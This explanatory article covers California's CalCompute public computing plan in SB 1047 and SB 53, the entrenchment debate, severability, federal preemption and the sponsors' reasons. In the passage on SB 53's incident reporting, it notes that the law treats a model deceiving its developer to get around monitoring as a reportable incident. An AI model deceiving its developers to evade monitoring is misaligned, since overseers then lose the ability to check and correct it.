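# Public computing power in frontier AI safety laws: CalCompute and the National AI Research Resource

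## Computing power, safety rules and the worry about large firms

CalCompute is a proposed public cloud computing cluster for California, a large group of linked machines that researchers and startups could use over the internet. The plan comes from two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in 2025.

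Most of each bill concerns catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack on its own, but a later section sets up a group to plan a public computer. The pairing looks odd because the safety rules restrain companies that build very large models, while the public computer would give more people the means to build models. Senator Scott Wiener's office nonetheless presented safety disclosure, public computing and whistleblower protection as a single package in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. A worry about large firms connects the two parts. Critics of SB 1047 feared that safety rules would strengthen the biggest AI companies, and a sponsor of both bills complained that a few companies already controlled the computing power that everyone else needs.

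### Compute and how the bills measure it

People in the field call computing power "compute", and use the same word for the chips and data centers that supply it. Training a model takes an enormous amount of compute. A language model is a set of numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts. The developer feeds in text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, the machine calculates a prediction, its error and a small correction to the weights.

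The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two for the prediction and about four for the correction. A model with 1.3 trillion weights, all of them active on each of 13 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. Doubling both the number of weights and the number of tokens quadruples the compute needed. Larger models trained on more data have generally performed better, so developers have kept paying for more compute.

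Both bills set their computing threshold at 10^26 operations. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models at the time were at roughly a tenth of that threshold.

Renters and public programs usually count in GPU-hours instead. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (typically a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. The leading Nvidia chips of 2024 were rated at about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 28 million GPU-hours. Real runs often reach less than half the rated speed, which raises the figure above 55 million. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, 55 million GPU-hours would cost about $110 million.

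The final text of SB 1047, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a new model only if its training compute passed a quantity threshold and cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices. The bill also defined a "computing cluster" as networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that minimum would take 100,000 of the chips in the example above, which at full speed would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

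### Who sells compute

A company that wants tens of millions of GPU-hours can build its own data centers or rent from a cloud provider. People often claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the rental market. Figures from 2026 come close to that, though the share depends on what one counts.

Synergy Research Group, in *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), gave Amazon 28 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 15 percent, or 63 percent together. This spending includes hosted private cloud, where a provider runs machines for one customer alone. In public cloud, where many customers share the provider's machines, the three had 67 percent, so "two-thirds" is right for that part of the market. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported Synergy's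 figures for the next quarter, when the three had 26, 19 and 16 percent of $168 billion in spending, or 61 percent together. Their combined share had been 62 percent a year earlier, so it barely changed even though Google gained three points and Amazon lost three.

These figures cover cloud services of every kind, including ordinary databases and web hosting. They also measure sales to customers, so they leave out the chips that companies such as Google use to train their own models. They show that cloud computing is concentrated, but not how concentrated the supply of AI chips is. The field of sellers is also changing. Haranas listed SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at 3 percent, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave at 2 percent each. Two companies that train frontier models, SpaceX and Anthropic, have therefore joined the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure.

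### The two safety bills

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final version would have imposed its first duties before training began. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown" (halting the training run and every copy of the model under its control), and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have described the tests for "critical harm" and stated when the developer would shut the model down. Critical harm chiefly meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight.

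The developer also could not offer a model to the public if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first offense and 30 percent after that. The maximum for a first offense would therefore exceed $10 million for any new model above the $100 million line. The bill also required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model.

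The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed it in late August after several rounds of amendment, as KQED reported in *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to a test based only on a model's size and cost, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and he did not mention CalCompute. His objection is in tension with the worry about large firms, because the size-and-cost test kept small companies out of the bill, and a law that judged models by risk alone could have covered some of them.

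Newsom then asked a group of academics for a report on how to regulate frontier models. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so the heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

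SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The law also bars developers from punishing safety staff who disclose serious dangers to the authorities.

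SB 53 drops several of the hardest requirements of SB 1047. It does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit, though a framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess risk. It has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### The entrenchment argument

The entrenchment argument is that safety rules favor the largest AI firms because those firms can most easily bear the cost of compliance. Suppose that protocols, auditors and lawyers cost a fixed $5 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. The expense might deter the smaller firm from ever training a large model, while having little effect on the larger one.

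According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), Wiener insisted that the bill affected only the largest, best-resourced companies and no small startups. If so, small companies would not bear the fixed cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with Wiener. Its staff pointed to the $100 million threshold, called the requirements "not onerous", and noted that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

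This answer does not refute the better versions of the argument, which do not depend on small companies having to comply. One concerns open models, whose weights a developer releases for anyone to download and adapt. Startups that cannot afford to train a large model build on these. If the law makes the original developer answerable for what others later do with the weights, the developer may stop releasing them, and startups that the law does not cover would lose the models they build on. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, raised this concern in June 2024 and told Bloomberg Law that the bill "might protect the Big Tech". The same article noted that the institute receives some funding from Google and IBM. Wiener promised changes, and the final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

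Another version of the worry is that exempting smaller firms could itself help the large ones. Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the bill risked "cementing into place the existing dominance" of large AI companies. To the defense that only a few major firms would have to comply, they replied that this created a "real danger that these firms can influence regulatory processes to protect their power". A regulator that deals with only five companies hears mostly from them, learns the technology from their staff, and may come to treat their existing practice as the standard newcomers must meet. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted legislators to look for ways small firms could safely meet the same requirements as large ones.

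The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued more narrowly that an earlier draft favored the largest existing models, and models built on them, over those that a new entrant trains from scratch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the group's submission, and the committee's amendments removed part of that difference by making developers responsible for derivative copies as well.

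These predictions were never tested, because SB 1047 never took effect, and neither Li nor the two representatives estimated the cost of compliance. The behavior of the large firms is some evidence against them. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which favored the bill, observed that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it, while xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favor it after its suggestions had influenced the text. Fortune (2024) likewise found "a wide swath of Big Tech" among the critics, alongside venture capital firms, startups and scientists such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. This opposition is strong evidence against the suspicion that the big companies had engineered the bill for their own benefit. It is weaker evidence against the predictions about the bill's effects, since a company can dislike a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more.

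Li's later position suggests that the particular rules mattered a great deal. Li and the two other leaders of the governor's expert group welcomed SB 53 as a step toward the "trust but verify" principles of their report. Their statement appears in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

### Concentrated compute and the public option

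The entrenchment argument is easy to confuse with an older complaint that often accompanies it, which is that too few companies control computing power, whatever the law says about safety. If every safety rule were repealed, a training run of 10^26 operations would still cost around $100 million, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google would still be the most likely to supply the computing power. Likewise, an expensive audit would still burden the smallest company required to buy one the most, even in a market with hundreds of cloud providers. The market shares above support the complaint about computing power, but they don't measure the cost of complying with a safety law.

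The difference matters because the proposed remedy acts on compute. A public option is a service that government provides alongside private sellers to widen access and put pressure on those sellers. It could help people who cannot pay commercial prices by serving them directly. It could also help people who never use it if private sellers cut prices or improve terms to compete, but the public service has to be big enough for those sellers to notice.

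The Economic Security Project claimed both benefits for CalCompute in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025). The group, whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill, said that three companies dominated the computing power needed for advanced AI and that CalCompute would "provide a public option" and "dilute this concentrated market". This is an advocate's account, and it claims more than the law provides, since the law orders a plan for the cluster but does not build it. The group also did not explain how cheaper computing power would lower the cost of complying with a safety rule. A startup with free GPU-hours would still have to write its own protocol if the law required one.

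Some critics of the safety rules supported the public cluster. Lofgren and Eshoo asked the Assembly to reject SB 1047, partly because it might entrench large companies, but said in the same letter that they would back its CalCompute provisions. Their reservation was that the sources of funding "remain unclear".

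## What the California bills say about CalCompute

Legislators redrafted the CalCompute provisions several times between February 2024 and September 2025, replacing an order to create a computer with an order to write a report about one. The version that became law, section 11546.8 of the California Government Code, has no effect until the Legislature sets money aside for it, which it had not done by the start of December 2026.

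### From consultants to a consortium

SB 1047 began with the more ambitious plan. Wiener's first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required the state's Department of Technology to commission consultants "to create a public cloud computing cluster". The cluster would be mainly for research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models and for "fostering equitable innovation". The consultants had to include people from national laboratories, public universities, and relevant professional associations or private companies.

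The draft listed seven matters for the consultants to address in their plan, some of which later versions omitted. The consultants had to identify the dominant cloud providers, compare their computing power and prices, and examine how California could use its existing computing capacity in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. They also needed a way to judge which uses of the cluster were appropriate and to reduce harm from what its users deployed. The department would have sent the Legislature a progress report every year, so the project was evidently meant to continue.

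The same draft would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to publish a uniform price schedule, and would have barred them from unlawful discrimination or "noncompetitive activity" over price or access. Developers who sold access to the largest models would have faced the same rule. The rule would have acted directly on the market for compute, without the state owning any chips, but the final bill omitted it.

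The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the Department of Technology. The consortium would develop "a framework for the creation of" the cluster, rather than create it, and report by 1 January 2026. The final text also dropped the emphasis on research into safe deployment in favor of broader goals about public benefit and access.

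After the veto, Wiener revived the plan for a public computer before the safety rules. SB 53 dates from January 2025, and the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) has only two parts. The first repeats the CalCompute plan from the vetoed bill nearly word for word, with the deadline moved to 1 January 2027. The second protects whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on compute to train a model. The bill did not require companies to publish safety frameworks or report incidents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a version from later that March, which added that consortium members would serve without pay and that the consortium would dissolve after it reported.

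The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in that narrow form. The safety duties were added in the Assembly in July, after the governor's expert group had published its final report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 16 July, describes a bill that would require developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. Its subject line was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". The enacted law's subject line is "Artificial intelligence models: large developers", and CalCompute comes after the safety rules.

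In April 2025 Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that CalCompute would conduct research into the safe and secure deployment of large models. The February 2024 draft had stated that purpose, but it was no longer in the bill.

| | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, early March 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Consultants | 14-member consortium | 14-member consortium | 14-member consortium |
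| Task | Create a cluster | Write a framework for one | Write a framework for one | Write a framework for one |
| Reporting | Every year | Once, by 1 January 2026 | Once, by 1 January 2027 | Once, by 1 January 2027, then dissolution |
| What triggers the provision | Money in a budget act | Money in a budget act | Money in a budget act or other measure | Money in a budget act or other measure |
| Safety duties on developers in the same bill | Yes | Yes | Whistleblower rules only | Yes |

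### Section 11546.8 step by step

The enacted section establishes the consortium within the Government Operations Agency, and its only task is to develop the framework for CalCompute. The framework must advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". CalCompute must serve at least two purposes, both broad enough to fit almost any public computing program: fostering research and innovation that benefits the public, and making innovation more equitable by "expanding access to computational resources".

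The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible". The wording is soft, probably because the state constitution gives the university broad powers to govern itself, and the Legislature usually asks it to take on programs rather than ordering it to. According to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), the university was considering an independent AI network in November 2026 but had made no formal proposal. The network would be similar to one for which the state's community colleges wanted $21 million. Section 11546.8 does not connect such a network to CalCompute.

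CalCompute must then include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to operate it and staff to help people use it. The law does not define "fully owned and hosted" or name an owner. The phrase most naturally means that the state or the university would own and run the machines rather than resell time on someone else's.

The 14 seats fall into four groups:

- four for the University of California, other academic research institutions and national laboratories, which the secretary of Government Operations fills
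- four for experts in technology and AI, which the secretary also fills
- three for labor organizations whose workers AI affects, which the speaker of the Assembly fills
- three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, which the Senate Rules Committee fills

The secretary, who heads the agency and serves in the governor's cabinet, therefore chooses eight of the 14 members. Earlier versions gave the secretary the same majority but set no quotas. Under the August 2024 text, the three appointing officials could have left out labor or appointed staff from other state departments, a category the enacted law omits. That law reserves no seats for startups, even though the sponsors described them as users. It also reserves none for companies that sell cloud services, though the secretary could appoint one of their engineers as a technical expert.

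The report to the Legislature must contain seven elements:

1. a survey of California's public, private and nonprofit cloud computing infrastructure
2. the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money
3. a governance structure and a plan for running the cluster
4. rules for its use, including how to decide which users and projects to support
5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it
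6. details of any proposed partnership, contract or license with a nongovernmental body, such as a technology company
7. ways to give priority to the existing public-sector workforce

The sixth element limits the others by requiring the report to show that every deal with a company is consistent with the preference for the University of California and the requirement of a fully owned and hosted platform. The consortium could recommend buying chips from Nvidia or hiring a contractor, but it would have trouble justifying a plan that consisted only of commercial cloud credits.

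The consortium dissolves once the agency submits the report. Section 11546.8 does not provide for a successor or set a deadline for the Legislature to respond. If the Legislature did nothing, the project would end without any official having failed in a duty.

Under the last subdivision, the whole section takes effect only after an appropriation, a legislature's legal authorization to spend money. Without one, the consortium does not legally exist, so the secretary, the speaker and the Rules Committee have no seats to fill and the agency does not have to report to the Legislature. The deadline of 1 January 2027 can therefore pass without anyone breaking the law. If an appropriation came after that date, the section would take effect with its only deadline already past.

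The UC CalCompute Coalition, a volunteer group that supports the project but is not part of the state government, explained on its website in 2026 that nobody could appoint the official consortium without an appropriation. It collected nominations for the seats in the meantime. The state then left CalCompute out of its budget in May. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), an independent group already working with the Government Operations Agency decided to form a consortium itself. Its director, Daniel Romo, said the agency "gave us their blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to report by 1 January.

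The names are easy to confuse. The group calls itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, and in a funding request on the website Manifund it used the name CalCompute alone, though it also stated that it was "not a government agency". It planned to write the report that SB 53 calls for and asked donors for $3,700 for language models and $10,000 to rent compute. Legislators may find the result useful, but it will not be the statutory report, because none of the group's members holds one of the 14 seats, and it will not trigger any part of section 11546.8.

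### What the plan leaves open

The enacted law requires only a plan for CalCompute. It lists what CalCompute "shall include", but does not require anyone to build it. Some official summaries suggested otherwise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for instance, described the consortium as a body that would "create a public computing cluster" for AI research and safety testing. For CalCompute to be built, the Legislature would have to act again after receiving the report, at least to fund construction.

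The bills also don't set a minimum size for CalCompute. SB 1047's definition of a "computing cluster" included a minimum capacity, but that minimum applied only to the chapter on safety, where it determined which private operators had to check their customers. SB 53 doesn't define a cluster. A university room with 100 chips, which could support experiments on small models, would therefore fit the description of CalCompute, and so would a data center with 100,000 chips, which could train a frontier model.

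The law does not set a price for using CalCompute. Access could be free for approved projects, priced to cover the cost of running the machines, or priced close to market rates. The price would determine whether CalCompute helped people who cannot afford commercial rates or mainly gave another supplier to people who can.

SB 53 does not specify who should be able to use CalCompute, although its supporters did. In the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly floor vote in September, Wiener promised startups and researchers "the resources needed to develop large-scale AI systems". The co-sponsors likewise described a cluster for academics and startups in California. SB 1047 included a finding that compute should be accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies, but SB 53's findings do not mention access to compute. A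 court or an agency could consult the supporters' statements as evidence of what legislators meant, but the operative text leaves the selection of users to the consortium's recommendations. A plan to serve only university laboratories would therefore comply, as would a plan to serve state agencies and nonprofits.

Later versions of the legislation contain fewer safety conditions. The first draft of SB 1047 directed CalCompute's planners to consider harm from what users deployed. The final version dropped that instruction but kept the requirement that operators of large clusters check their customers. Those operators also had to be able to shut down a customer's work. It is doubtful that these rules would have bound CalCompute, because they applied to a "person", and the bill's definition of that word appeared to mean nongovernmental bodies. SB 53 does not require any operator, public or private,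 to check its customers. The consortium could recommend safety conditions, such as a ban on certain biological research or a requirement that users test their models, but it does not have to.

CalCompute users would still be subject to the rest of SB 53, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute a developer uses, regardless of who owns it. A startup that managed to train a frontier model on CalCompute would have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It would have to publish a full safety framework only if its revenue made it a large frontier developer.

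### Two laws in one act

SB 53 places its safety rules in the Business and Professions Code, its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code and CalCompute in Section 11546.8 of the Government Code. The whistleblower rules refer to the safety rules, but there are no cross-references between either set of rules and the CalCompute section.

As a result, neither the safety rules nor CalCompute depends on the other. The safety rules took effect in 2026, as the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) records, while CalCompute remained dormant. A developer must publish its safety framework even though the state has not funded the cluster, and donating chips to CalCompute would not exempt a company from the safety rules. The Legislature could also repeal those rules and still fund the consortium.

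The act also has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain law wherever they can work without it. SB 1047 had a similar clause. California courts do not treat such a clause as conclusive. They ask whether the surviving part is grammatically, functionally and volitionally separate from the invalid part. "Volitionally separate" means that the Legislature would have adopted the surviving part by itself.

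CalCompute would very likely pass the severability test. It has its own section, and a group of experts can plan a computer whether or not Google publishes a safety framework. There is also unusually good evidence that the Legislature was willing to have CalCompute without the safety rules, because the Senate unanimously passed a version of SB 53 that contained CalCompute and no safety reporting. Legislators must also have been willing to have the safety rules without CalCompute, because they made only CalCompute depend on an appropriation.

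### Federal preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, is a bigger threat to state AI laws than a partial defeat in court. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so preemption of its safety rules would not by itself remove CalCompute.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a single national framework for AI in place of differing state rules. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025), pointed out that only Congress, not the president, can legislate to preempt state laws. Section 8 of the order therefore directed White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress. The recommendation must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on some subjects, including "AI compute and data center infrastructure,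 other than generally applicable permitting reforms" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

A state-owned computing cluster easily fits those words. The mention of permitting suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about where companies may build private data centers, which could support a narrower reading. Even under that reading, another exemption, for the state's own procurement and use of AI, might protect some of what CalCompute did. No similar exemption covers SB 53's duties on developers, which concern neither child safety nor infrastructure and are the kind of state regulation of frontier models that the order set out to limit.

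The exemption restricts only what the advisers recommend, though, and Congress can ignore it. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), noted that the order also requires federal agencies to consider whether to make discretionary grants conditional on states refraining from regulating AI. California could lose a grant because of its safety rules even if no federal official objected to CalCompute.

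The effect of a federal statute on each half of SB 53 would depend on the statute's wording. A bill that followed section 8 closely would override the safety duties and expressly exempt state computing programs. A bill without that exemption might have nearly the same effect if it prohibited only regulation. The moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, and the Senate removed that July, was of this type. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or otherwise regulate AI models. It would have had little effect on section 11546.8, the CalCompute provision, because that section does not regulate anyone. To block CalCompute, Congress would need to forbid states to provide computing, or make federal money conditional on their not providing it.

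Courts also tend to treat a state that provides or buys something differently from a state that regulates. In a 1993 case about the cleanup of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court held that federal labor law did not prevent a state agency from setting labor terms for its own construction project, as a private owner could. In 1986, it had ruled that Wisconsin could not refuse to buy from companies that repeatedly broke labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. By analogy, California could probably run a public computer even if federal law banned states from regulating AI. Its legal position would be weaker if it gave computing time only to companies that followed California's safety rules.

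A recent proposal would make CalCompute more vulnerable to federal preemption. According to StateScoop, a Government Operations Agency report of 16 November 2026 recommended establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned resource where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. It would be funded by a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organizations. These outside bodies review AI models for safety risks, and California began to regulate them under a law signed in September. If the Legislature adopted this plan, a federal statute that overrode the verification system could also cut off CalCompute's income, even if the statute exempted state computing programs by name.

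## Why the sponsors joined public computing to safety rules

Wiener has put safety rules and a public computer into the same legislation three times, though SB 53 did not legally need to contain both. He began in September 2023 with SB 294, five months before SB 1047. SB 294 was an intent bill, which states what the Legislature means to do and lets the author collect comments before writing the full text. Its early date counts against explanations that assume the pairing came about later, once outside groups or critics got involved.

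### The sponsors

In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsors are outside groups that help write it and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. SB 53 had the same sponsors, except that Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit that organized a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In its letter supporting SB 1047, which the Senate Judiciary Committee excerpted in April 2024, the Fund warned that the next generation of models might have dangerous new abilities. Encode Justice, now called Encode AI, began as a movement of teenagers worried about AI. In its letter to the same committee, it listed testing, cybersecurity, limits on harmful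 uses and monitoring after release. Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, works on policies to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. When Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53 in July 2025, Encode AI (2025) applauded them in a press release.

Economic Security California Action has a different political background. It belongs to a national network that campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power, and it treated the public computer as the main part of SB 1047. On the day Wiener introduced the bill, the group published *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024). The headline did not mention safety, and the text introduced the testing rules with the words "along with".

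Each group mostly promoted its own half of the bill but was willing to defend the other. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, praised SB 1047 for making AI "accessible to academic researchers and startups" as well as for its safety rules. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, welcomed the bill's "sector-wide preventative safety measures" when the Senate passed it (Economic Security California Action, 2024).

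### The reasons they gave

Wiener's stated purpose for CalCompute changed over two years. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office's announcement of SB 294, described a computing cluster for research on how to build large AI systems safely. The cluster would also help small businesses, but the announcement emphasized steering research toward safe practices. The office said the plan built on Stanford University's proposal for a National Research Cloud, a federal service that would supply academics with computing power.

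By February 2024 Wiener was putting more weight on who would take part. In his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, he said that access for startups, researchers and community groups would help align AI systems with "the values and needs of California communities". He did not explain how, but presumably people outside the large companies would build or adapt models for purposes that those companies neglect.

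In 2025 Senator Scott Wiener responded to the criticism that safety rules hold back innovation. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 53 would let California "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". That September his office called CalCompute "an industrial policy for AI", which describes an economic program more than a laboratory for safety research.

Olle's reasons stayed much the same. She argued that people with good ideas in science or medicine could not pursue them because AI takes so much money and computing power. In May 2024 she said the beneficiaries would be researchers, academics and startups "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest". She also argued that companies that build AI to dominate a market will use the business practices that have worked for them before, and that AI built to serve the public "would function as a safeguard against such abuse".

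Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, made the public-option argument most fully in a January 2025 guest commentary for CalMatters, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. She compared compute to a highway system and CalCompute to the Postal Service. She argued that a public network would add to private cloud services without replacing them, and would serve entrepreneurs now priced out. She also argued that it would be under no pressure to put commercial interests first, because it would not need to make a profit.

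Computing power is harder to share than a highway, so the comparison makes the proposal look better than it is. An uncongested road can take one more car with almost no effect on other drivers, but while one team is using a chip, nobody else can. Whoever runs a public cluster therefore has to choose among applicants or charge them, and the benefit Foster described depends on how they choose. Her argument also requires CalCompute to do more than provide access. California could give startups access by buying them time on Amazon's machines, but that would not weaken Amazon's position in the market and might strengthen it.

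### Computing power for people who check safety claims

The two halves are also connected more directly. Safety rules, especially those that rely on disclosure, lead companies to make claims that outsiders ought to check, and checking takes computing power. The sponsors only hinted at this in public. Wiener spoke of research into the safe deployment of large models, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2025 that CalCompute would support "AI research and safety testing".

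To justify CalCompute, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a March 2024 Washington Post article, which reported that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 GPUs, about 5,000 times the 68 that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had for all its work. The article also reported that industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, while academics produced three.

Suppose a company publishes a finding that its model cannot give much help to someone making a biological weapon. To test this, an outside team would put thousands of hostile questions to the model. If the weights were available, the team would also retrain the model slightly to see whether that removed its safeguards. The weights of a model with 1.3 trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, fill 2.6 terabytes of memory, which takes at least 33 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If Stanford's 68 chips were of that kind,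 the group could hold two copies of the model and would have almost nothing left for other research. Retraining the model takes several times more memory than holding its weights.

So the argument is sound for open models, where a lack of computing power can stop an outside researcher. It is much weaker for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, because researchers need the company's permission even if they have free computing power. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess risk, but it does not require them to give independent researchers access. A right of access to the models, which researchers could exercise on public machines, would have linked CalCompute more closely to the safety rules, but none of the three bills included one.

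### Four explanations

The sponsors may have had reasons other than the ones they stated, and people who followed the bills have suggested several. The evidence is thin. Calvin gave one long interview, a few anonymous supporters talked to a blogger, and some of the correspondence is not public. When the San Francisco Public Press investigated late changes to SB 53 for *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a legislative committee cited a legal exemption to withhold any direct communications with Wiener and his staff. Much of what follows is therefore inferred from dates and texts.

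After the veto, Astral Codex Ten described the combination as a trade between allies, relying on anonymous supporters of SB 1047. It said that the Economic Security Project had come up with CalCompute, and that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with that of the AI safety groups. The dates fit this account badly, because SB 294 already included CalCompute by name in September 2023. Calvin told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener published the intent bill first and then contacted the three groups, which supplied the technical detail. If he is right, the groups joined a package that already combined public computing with safety rules.

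This does not quite rule out the trade. Wiener's office said it had consulted many experts before publishing SB 294, and the Economic Security Project could have been among them, although the announcement does not name it. The web page for an interview with Olle, *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, also credits her with "a hand in" CalCompute, which would be true whether she proposed it or only developed it. The group is more likely to have brought to the bargain the rule that cloud companies and model developers publish uniform prices. That rule is not in the SB 294 announcement. It first appears in SB 1047, and Economic Security California Action defended it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The group remained a sponsor after the Legislature dropped the pricing rule, so either CalCompute was enough for it or it had come to care about the rest of the bill.

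One explanation is that the sponsors based both the safety rules and public computing on the same principle: companies competing for profit will neglect things the public needs, including safety, so government should restrain them and also build computing resources of its own. The sponsors did talk this way. Calvin described safety as a collective action problem, in which each company left to itself will choose speed and revenue, and Olle contrasted AI that serves the public with AI built for market dominance. SB 294 also fits this explanation, because Wiener combined the two policies in it before there was a coalition to satisfy.

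It is hard to tell whether the sponsors' position reflected a shared principle or a stable alliance, because both would leave much the same evidence. Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 when it contained CalCompute and whistleblower protection but no safety reporting, which suggests they were committed to the public computer. But the passages the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted from their joint letter that spring were only about whistleblowers. The bill texts also give some evidence against a strong form of the principle, in which public computing and safety are one idea. Drafters who held that view would probably have protected the wording that tied CalCompute to safety research, but it was gone from the final text of SB 1047, and Wiener did not put it back in SB 53.

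CalCompute gave Wiener a reply to critics because it let him present a regulatory bill as good for the industry. The campaign website *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* listed the cluster under "Supports AI competition and innovation". Wiener first proposed the cluster with SB 294, before SB 1047 had any critics, but he may have expected them. The SB 294 announcement introduced CalCompute as a way "to ensure California remains the center of AI innovation".

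Supporters rarely used CalCompute to answer the criticism that SB 1047 would entrench the largest companies. When the Chamber of Progress made that argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024, Wiener responded that the duties covered only a handful of developers and that most startups would have "zero new duties". In the August interview, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Calvin about the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that large firms would turn the rules to their own advantage. He pointed to the $100 million threshold and did not mention CalCompute. Rodriguez's summary of the bill for listeners left CalCompute among "a few other bits and pieces".

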